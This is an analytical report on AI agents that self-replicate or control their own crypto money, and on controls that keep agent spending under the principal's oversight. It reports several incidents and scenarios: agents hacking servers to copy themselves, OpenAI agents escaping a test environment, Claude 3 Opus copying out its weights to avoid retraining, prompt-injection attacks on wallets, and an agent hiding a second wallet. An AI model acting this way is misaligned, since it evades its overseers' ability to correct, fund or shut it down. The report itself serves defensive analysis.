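An agent that breaks into other people's computers needs neither money nor identification. Most of the recent evidence on self-replication concerns this route.

In RepliBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of early 2025, had a success rate above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it could try each task ten times, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). But RepliBench tested the tasks separately, so no model had to complete all the steps in one run.

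Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested breaking in and copying together. They told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model and its software onto it, and get the copy running. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The Claude agents copied Qwen, an open-weight model, because they had no access to their own weights. A smaller Qwen model, which can run on a single A100 graphics chip, copied itself in 33% of its runs.

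In another experiment, the small Qwen model spread from a server in Canada to three others, in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy attacked the next server without human help, and the whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

The experiment made the break-in easy. Each server had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, and the agents knew which server to attack. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find vulnerable servers with suitable chips, which are still a small fraction of the servers on the internet. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle.

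Other researchers have built a worm that runs its AI model on the computers it breaks into, so it has no hosting bill and no model company can cut it off. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, reports that the worm found a weakness about 80% of the time, exploited it in 53% of those cases, and copied itself in 88% of the cases where the exploit worked. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 37%.

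Copies may soon run on cheaper hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic tested whether models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Smaller models could do many of the steps but not the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

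Gregory Kurtzer, head of the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the devices without passwords. He has a point about the headline, and the study includes the caveat that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator", as Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. But his objection does not affect the comparison between models, since they all faced the same unprotected devices.

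A review from the same month, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), still calls the evidence on self-replication speculative and conflicting. It bases this on RepliBench and one other 2025 study, so it does not reflect the higher success rates of 2026. But it is right that neither study showed an agent replicating for a sustained period while also obtaining resources and avoiding detection. The 2026 experiments have not shown this either.

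No one has reported a full escape outside an experiment. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes a full escape from breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a test environment, both of which have happened. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, they had been exchanging passwords and methods on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems.

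Being able to self-replicate also doesn't mean a model will try to. Air and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as models' success rate on the relevant tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Researchers have provoked related behaviour by training Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without those documents.

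An agent that could copy itself onto stolen computers would not need a wallet, and controls on its money would not stop it. Money could still help the agent stay hidden. The owner of a hacked server may notice that its chips are busy and remove the agent, whereas a hosting company has little reason to investigate a customer who pays on time.

### How long would $50,000 last?

Both Truth Terminal and Lobstar Wilde received about $50,000 in crypto near the start. The number of days an agent can run on a sum like this is its balance divided by the amount it loses each day:

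*days = balance ÷ (daily cost − daily income)*

Air and colleagues put the price of renting one A100 chip at $1 to $2 an hour, and two of the faster H100 chips at $5 to $8. At $2 an hour, an A100 costs $48 a day, so an agent with $50,000 and no income could rent one for about 1,042 days, or almost three years.

| Server | Cost per day | Days with no income | Days if income covers half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
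| One A100 at $1 an hour | $24 | 2,083 | 4,167 |
| One A100 at $2 an hour | $48 | 1,042 | 2,083 |
| Two H100s at $5 an hour | $120 | 417 | 833 |
| Two H100s at $8 an hour | $192 | 260 | 521 |

The cheapest server in the table can run the small Qwen model that copied itself in a third of its trials, but not the largest models. An agent that bought answers from a leading company's model would have to pay for those as well as the server.

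Each extra dollar of daily income adds more time as income approaches the daily cost. At a cost of $48 a day, an agent that earns $24 a day doubles the time its money lasts, to about 5.7 years. One that earns $47 loses only $1 a day, so its money would last 137 years. At $48 the balance stops falling, and the agent could continue with almost nothing in its wallet. Above $48 it can save for a second server. If a copy on that server also earned more than it cost, the original would have to pay only the start-up costs.

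Earning $48 a day may be difficult. An agent selling market reports for one cent each would need 4,800 sales a day, or one every 18 seconds. Ling and colleagues' lowest estimate of genuine x402 trade on Base was $187,861 over 280 days, or about $671 a day across all sellers, which would pay for only 14 of these servers. Their highest estimate, $20.3 million, would pay for about 1,500. Most of the sellers were probably not agents supporting themselves, and copies of the same agent would compete for the same customers. Begging would not help much either, since a $20 donation would pay for ten hours.

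The price of renting chips could also rise. According to Clark, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that if one H100 could run an AI as good as a human software engineer, people would pay over $250,000 a year to rent the chip. Patel puts that at 15 times the current price, which implies that an H100 now rents for about $16,700 a year. The same $50,000 would last three years at today's price but 73 days at $250,000 a year. An agent that good could presumably earn more, but it would have to outbid everyone else who wanted the chip.

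Buying cheap hardware would lower the bill but slow the model down. Zhou and Freeman ran a model across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each, or $825 in total. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 500-token answer would take over 21 minutes.

These numbers measure how long an agent could keep running if its principal stopped paying for it but did nothing else. A principal who knows where the server is may be able to shut the agent down within minutes, even if it has enough money for three years.

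### Automaton, the agent that has to pay or stop

In February 2026, the developer Sigil Wen released Automaton, an open-source agent program, as part of a larger project. Bankless explains that the program checks its wallet balance at regular intervals, spends less when the balance runs low, and stops when it reaches zero. The project also runs Conway Cloud, where the agent can buy its computing.

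BestHub reports that over 18,000 agents registered within a few days. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with Wen, describes thousands of agents upgrading themselves and using up $1,000 of server credit within minutes as they competed to make money. Neither figure shows how many agents earned more than they spent. If one agent spent $1,000 every ten minutes, $50,000 would last just over eight hours. Server credit is also a subsidy, so an agent that depends on it isn't covering its own costs.

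The people who run Conway Cloud can switch off an agent's server whether or not the agent has paid, although Automaton's promoters described Automaton as "sovereign" and in need of no human operator. Those people themselves depend on the companies that supply the leading models. The agent could look for another host, since the code is public, but it would then face the identity checks that Conway lets it avoid.

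Critics have objected more to the project's aim than to its current abilities. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin publicly opposed the project because he thinks lengthening the feedback loop between humans and AI is bad, according to BestHub. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* connects it to "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose influence as AI takes over more of the economy. Bankless found it worrying that the design puts survival ahead of completing a task, given how far some models have gone to avoid being turned off.

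Wen argues that the project contributes to safety because it is better to develop such agents in the open than in private. Openness lets other people study the agents, and Automaton logs the changes it makes to itself. But anyone can copy the public code and remove the logging.

The rule that an agent must pay or stop could also cause trouble even if no agent wants to survive. If thousands of slightly different agents start with the same amount of money, those that earn too little will shut down. The rest will tend to be good at making money, and some may do so by spamming or cheating people. A principal who reviewed their work might have stopped those agents, but the rule removes only the unprofitable ones.

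### Why spare cash weakens a principal's control

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), Michael Jensen defined "free cash flow" as the cash left after a company has funded every project expected to return more than its cost of capital. Shareholders would usually benefit if the company paid this cash out to them, but managers often prefer to keep it because a bigger company gives them more power and often higher pay.

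The spare cash also lets managers avoid scrutiny. Without it, they would have to raise money for new projects from lenders or investors, who examine the plans and can refuse. Jensen's main example was the oil industry, which became very rich when prices rose in the 1970s. Oil companies kept spending heavily on exploration that brought poor returns, and they bought businesses they knew little about, such as the retail company Mobil bought.

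A principal who pays an agent's bills is in a similar position to Jensen's investors. Suppose a company sends its agent $1,440 a month for a $48-a-day server. Each month the company has a reason to look at what the agent has done, and it can send less or nothing. If the agent instead has $50,000 in a wallet that the company can't draw on, the agent won't need to ask for money for almost three years, and if its income covers its costs, it may never need to.

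This matters even if the agent is loyal. Jensen's managers could sincerely believe in a bad project. Similarly, an agent that writes market reports might keep writing them for years after the company stopped reading them, because nothing has interrupted it.

The comparison has limits. Jensen assumed that managers want to run larger companies, whereas Air and colleagues say current AI systems may have no lasting drive to replicate. They also warn that developers are training agents to pursue longer tasks, which could encourage such a drive because an agent is more likely to finish if it keeps running and has plenty of resources. A company can also shut down its own agent far more easily than shareholders can remove a chief executive.

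But shutting an agent down is a drastic response to a small problem. A company that controls the agent's budget can cut it by a third, pay for one more week, or refuse a single purchase. Without that control, the company may have to either tolerate the agent's spending or stop all of the agent's work.

Jensen proposed debt as a remedy because a company that owes regular interest has to pay out cash or risk bankruptcy. The nearest equivalent for an agent would be a wallet that automatically returns everything above a set balance to the principal. The principal would have to set this up while it still controlled the wallet, before the agent became rich.

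## How can people keep control of the money an agent spends?

A principal can keep control of an agent's spending by putting limits where the agent can't change them, such as in a smart contract that holds the money or at a company that signs the payments. These limits work well for the money they cover, but that doesn't include money the agent receives in a wallet of its own.

### Why an instruction is weaker than a limit

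If a company wants its agent to spend no more than $50 a day, the simplest method is to write that limit in the agent's prompt, the text that instructs the AI model. The model will usually comply, but it may miscount, lose track after a crash, as Lobstar Wilde did, or let a stranger talk it out of the rule, as Freysa did.

The company could instead add a check to the agent's software, so that ordinary code, rather than the model, totals the day's payments and blocks any that would exceed $50. But if the private key is on the same machine, an intruder or an agent that can run code can skip the check and sign a payment directly, and the blockchain will accept it.

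A signing service or smart contract that enforces the limit closes this gap, because the agent has no key that can move the money by itself. The limit applies even if the agent is mistaken, manipulated or hostile.

Coinbase for Agents connects AI agents to customers' accounts at the Coinbase exchange. Coinbase warns customers that an instruction to the agent is not a spending limit that its servers enforce. For example, one sample prompt in the documentation tells the agent to spend no more than 1 USDC in total on research. Coinbase's servers cap each x402 payment at 5 USDC, so an agent that misread the prompt could pay 1 USDC twenty times without reaching that cap.

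AI developers mostly try to make the model itself safe. Allen and colleagues expect this to prove inadequate as agents gain autonomy and access to infrastructure. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but one bad payment can be enough to empty a wallet. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) points companies that deploy agents to established "deterministic" controls, which always give the same answer to the same request.

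### Caps, payee lists and keys that expire

A principal can enforce a spending cap on a blockchain by putting the money in a smart contract that recognises two keys. The principal's key can change the rules, and the agent's key can only request payments. If the daily limit is *L* and the agent has already spent *s* that day, the contract allows a payment of *a* only if *s* + *a* ≤ *L*. It can also check the recipient's address against a list of approved payees.

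If a $50 daily limit resets at midnight, the agent can spend $50 at 11:59 pm and another $50 two minutes later. A limit over any 24-hour period prevents this. The contract enforcing the limit must also cover indirect payments, since tokens such as USDC let a holder authorise another address to withdraw money later. If the contract counted only direct transfers, the agent could authorise another address to take the whole balance.

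A spending cap slows losses but doesn't stop them, so an agent that nobody is watching can still waste $1,500 in a month under a $50 daily cap. A payee list restricts whom the agent can pay but not what it buys, and it offers little protection if an approved seller is dishonest or is a marketplace where anyone can sell. Both safeguards fail completely if the agent gets the owner's key.

They are also awkward to combine with x402. When a smart contract wallet holds the USDC, the token's contract queries the wallet to check whether the agent's signature is valid. The standard query is read-only, so the wallet can't use it to update a running total of the agent's spending. One workaround is to release $50 a day to an ordinary wallet that the agent uses for x402. This keeps the cap but loses the payee list, because the ordinary wallet can pay anyone.

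A company, rather than a smart contract, can enforce the spending limits. According to Circle's *Agent wallets*, users can set USDC spending limits, and the agent never gets the shares of the key. The user depends on Circle's systems to apply the limits correctly.

The principal can also give the agent a temporary key. A private key has no built-in expiry date, so the wallet contract records an end time and after that time rejects anything signed with the key. This helps if a thief finds an old key or if everyone has forgotten that an agent is still running, but not if a thief acts at once, because an Ethereum payment can settle within seconds. If the principal's software renews the key automatically, the key in effect never expires. But if a person has to renew it each week, the agent needs regular approval to keep spending, much as Jensen's managers would if they had to ask investors for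 cash.

### Second signatures and circuit breakers

A wallet can require two signatures, one from the agent and one from a person. Marino and Juels suggest that a more trusted agent could provide the second signature instead of a person. A manipulated agent could then propose a theft but not complete it without the second signer's approval.

Requiring a second signature works only if the second signer understands the payment. A person who approves hundreds of routine requests will probably stop reading them, and Marino and Juels call for research into how agents might deceive people into such "rubber-stamp" approval. Signers can also be shown false information. In the Bybit theft of February 2025, the exchange's staff approved a transfer that looked routine because hackers had altered the software that displayed it.

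Principals can save effort by requiring human approval only for payments above, say, $20. But an attacker can then get the agent to make ten $19 payments instead of one $190 payment, so the threshold also needs a daily spending cap.

A circuit breaker suspends an agent after unusual spending. If an agent normally spends $2 an hour, the wallet might stop all payments once the agent has spent $10 within an hour, and resume them only after the principal has looked into the spending. A monitoring company can operate the breaker with a key that can pause the wallet but can't spend from it, so a thief who stole the key could interrupt payments but not take the money.

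A circuit breaker that reacts after a payment would not have saved Lobstar Wilde's tokens, because the agent sent them all in one transfer. A check before signing could have held any transfer over, say, a tenth of the wallet. However, a patient attacker can stay just below the threshold, and a rival can trigger the safeguard on purpose to halt the agent. A busy day of legitimate payments can also trigger it if the activity looks like theft.

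Marino and Juels also propose kill switches for smart contracts that agents publish, such as the pyramid scheme in their story. A kill switch would help if a contract had a mistake in it. An agent that meant to defraud people could leave the switch out, unless its principal controlled which contracts it could publish.

### Tokens that allow a payment to be reversed

Every safeguard so far acts before the money leaves or limits how much more can follow. Marino and Juels also mention reversible transactions, citing a 2022 design by Wang and colleagues. In that design, the victim has a set period after a transfer to ask a panel of judges to freeze the disputed tokens. If the judges find that a theft took place, the token's contract returns the tokens to the victim.

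For an agent's principal, this would restore something close to a bank's power to return a suspect payment. A thief would try to swap the tokens for something irreversible before anyone noticed. The design can follow the tokens to their next holders, but those holders may be innocent, so exchanges would have reason to pay less for recently received tokens or refuse them.

A seller might accept the small risk of sending a one-cent report immediately, but would be unwise to deliver $4,000 of work while the buyer could still challenge the payment. The judges would also need to be honest, quick and cheap, which is hard to arrange for disputes over a few dollars. USDC and USDT don't give the payer this right to a reversal.

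Marino and Juels would apply such controls only to AI agents, because they think the blockchain community would otherwise reject them. This seems difficult, since a blockchain doesn't record whether a person or an agent signed a payment.

### What a signed AP2 mandate proves

The mandates in Google's AP2 are signed documents meant to show a seller that a user allowed an agent to buy something. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

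If the user is present, the agent finds the goods and the seller signs a description of the final basket and price. The user then sees it and signs both mandates. The screen for this step must run on ordinary code, without a language model, so that a manipulated agent can't change what the user sees.

If the user will be away, they sign "open" mandates in advance. These set conditions, such as a maximum price, and name the agent's public key. Once the agent finds something suitable, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key. AP2 recommends that the open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. The agent also mustn't reuse an open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt, because otherwise it could buy several things with one permission.

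The seller can check three things:

- the user signed the mandate, or an agent whose key appears in the user's open mandate did
- the basket is the one the seller offered, which the seller confirms by comparing hashes
- the purchase meets every condition that applies to it.

The company that has the user's payment details makes similar checks before releasing them. In a later dispute, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what the user and each company saw.

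None of this shows that the agent made a sensible choice. Suppose a user asks for a printer under $200, and a dishonest seller hides text in a product page that tells agents all other models are unsafe. The agent buys a poor printer for $195. The signatures are genuine, the basket matches and the price is within the limit. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which tested attacks on AP2, explains that the protocol enforces correct cryptography but doesn't guarantee that the information behind a mandate is trustworthy.

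AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The conditions are meant to limit the damage, so the user in this example loses at most $200.

That limit exists only if somebody sets it. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) found that AP2's sample agent for purchases with a user present creates both mandates without any conditions. This weakness is modest while a person reviews each basket, but it would be serious if a developer adapted the sample for unattended shopping and forgot to add conditions. AP2 also doesn't restrict payments to sellers that don't ask for a mandate, so it can't replace a limit on the wallet.

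### Keeping the money in an identified account

Two products launched in 2026 avoid self-custodied wallets. Coinbase for Agents opened on 11 June, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Lets User Connects AI Agents to Trading Accounts* (2026). It lets an agent trade and make payments from a customer's existing account, where Coinbase holds the keys and has already checked the customer's identity. The customer can restrict the agent to a separate portfolio that holds only some of their money. Coinbase compares this to giving someone a gift card instead of a bank account.

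At launch, Coinbase said that exact spending rules would come soon. Bulusu (2026), in *Coinbase rolls out server-enforced guardrails for agentic trading*, reported their arrival on 12 November, five months later. Customers can now cap the value of each order and the total value of all orders in any 24 hours. Setting a cap to zero pauses new orders, but there is no default cap. The caps don't apply when the agent closes an investment or converts one currency to another.

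The agent can't withdraw money from Coinbase, except through an x402 payment of up to 5 USDC to a data provider on Coinbase's list. This makes theft difficult, but the agent can still lose money by trading badly, even with a cap on order size.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched on 13 November, uses ordinary payment cards. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), agents never get the real card details, and every purchase needs a security check. The user reviews the items and the total, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network issues a substitute number, which the agent uses to pay (Pogorelec, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, 2026).

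| | Coinbase for Agents | ChatGPT Wallet | Smart-contract wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the money? | In the customer's Coinbase account | In the customer's card account | In a contract on a blockchain |
| What limits the agent? | Caps on orders, if the customer sets them, and 5 USDC per x402 payment | The user approves each purchase | Whatever rules the owner has put in the contract |
| Whom can it pay? | Data providers on Coinbase's list | Shops that accept cards and don't block agents | Any approved address |
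| Can the customer undo a payment? | No, x402 payments are final | Sometimes, through a card dispute | Only if the recipient agrees |
| How does the customer stop the agent? | By cancelling its access in the account settings | By declining the purchase | By using the owner's key to remove the agent's key |

Principals who use these protections accept that other companies can block their agents' transactions. Coinbase monitors the payments and could block one, but its terms make the customer solely responsible for reviewing what the agent does. ChatGPT Wallet users keep their cards' protection for eligible disputes, such as a defective item, but sellers may refuse to deal with their agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform and that United Airlines plans to block them from booking tickets.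 Fraud filters may also reject purchases that the user has approved.

A self-custodied wallet avoids these refusals, and sellers learn less about its owner. But if the owner loses the key that controls the contract, no company can restore it. A card is the better choice for a person who wants an agent to order household goods, but a business that buys thousands of one-cent reports could not practically approve every purchase.

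### A $50 cap and three failures

Suppose a company puts 1,000 USDC in a smart-contract wallet. Its agent may pay one approved data supplier up to $50 in any 24 hours. The company keeps the owner's key on a separate device. The agent needs one $10 report a day.

First, a software fault causes the agent to order the same report every minute. The first five payments succeed and the contract rejects the rest, so the company wastes $40 that day. If nobody notices for a week, it wastes $280. Without the cap, the agent would spend the whole balance in 100 minutes. The money goes to a known supplier, which may agree to refund it.

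Next, an attacker hides text in a web page telling the agent to send its entire balance to the attacker's address. The agent reads the page and tries to pay, but the contract rejects the payment because the address isn't on the list. The attacker could still make the agent buy $50 of useless reports a day, though only the supplier would profit. A cleverer attacker would have the agent tell the company that the supplier had changed its address. If an employee believed this and approved the attacker's address, the attacker could collect $50 a day and empty the wallet in 20 days.

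In the third case, the agent creates a second wallet, for which its software generates a new private key. The agent earns 200 USDC by selling summaries of the reports to strangers and spends it on a server. The contract still has the company's money and has enforced every rule correctly, but its cap, payee list and circuit breaker don't apply to the 200 USDC, because that money never passed through it. An expiring key, a second signature or keeping the company's money at Coinbase would not have helped either.

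The company's one defence at this point is to restrict the agent's computer instead of its wallet. If the machine can connect only to the supplier and a few other approved services, the agent can't offer its summaries for sale or send a payment to the network. But this restriction also rules out many useful jobs, and agents have sometimes broken out of restricted environments, as OpenAI's did.

### Finding a wallet that the principal didn't create

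Developers can test a model before releasing it. Marino and Juels want evaluators to test whether each agent can learn to use crypto, even if its developers never gave it a wallet. For agents that will have access to crypto, they propose testing whether the agent creates fraudulent contracts, hides its payments through mixers or buys things on the dark web. Some tests of self-replication already check whether a model can set up a bitcoin wallet.

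Creating a wallet takes only a few lines of code, so a capable model can almost certainly do it. A more useful test checks whether the model creates one when nobody has asked, and whether it hides the wallet afterwards. A good result would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a model may act differently outside the test, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model after its release.

Marino and Juels suggest that exchanges and tracing firms look for agents on the blockchain by monitoring known agent accounts and searching other transactions for patterns typical of software. Agents are much harder to find when their accounts are unknown, as the wide gap between Hodge's two estimates for x402 showed.

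Even an accurate detector of hidden wallets would raise many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 out of a million wallets belong to agents hiding money from their principals. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 900 hidden wallets and 9,990 innocent ones, so only about one alarm in 12 would be right. Freezing every flagged wallet would be unreasonable. Marino and Juels propose a milder response, in which platforms that can block funds ask for evidence of human approval, such as a biometric check on a phone, before allowing an unusual payment. An agent with no cooperative human couldn't provide this evidence, but it might be able to pay somebody to do so.

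Sellers of computing power could also identify their customers. An agent needs a server to keep running after its principal stops supporting it, and at $48 a day its 200 USDC would pay for four days. If the host asked which company was renting the server and confirmed the answer with that company, the principal would learn about the second wallet almost immediately. This check can work even when nobody can trace or freeze the money.

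Its weakness is that every host would have to take part. Conway Cloud already sells servers to agents without a human account, and an agent that breaks into other people's computers doesn't need to rent a server. The check would probably be most effective against agents that need the fastest chips, which fewer companies sell, and least effective against agents that can run on cheap hardware.

### Do strict controls defeat the purpose of an agent?

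Approving payments takes up time that people use agents to save. If each approval takes ten seconds, a person needs 50 minutes a day to supervise an agent that makes 300 one-cent purchases, or $3 of spending. A list of approved payees blocks purchases from sellers the agent has never dealt with before, which is where x402 is most useful. A company whose competitors remove such controls may feel pressure to do the same.

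This objection is a good one against approving every payment but much weaker against caps. A cap takes no time until the agent reaches it, and it makes leaving the agent alone safer because the principal knows the most the agent can lose. OpenAI is planning a similar change, according to Constantin, and expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods.

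The principal can also set different limits for different sellers. In the $50 example, the company could let the agent spend up to $2 of the daily allowance with sellers that aren't on the list. An attacker could then steal up to $2 a day, but the company might accept that risk so that the agent can buy 200 one-cent reports a day without anyone having to approve the sellers.
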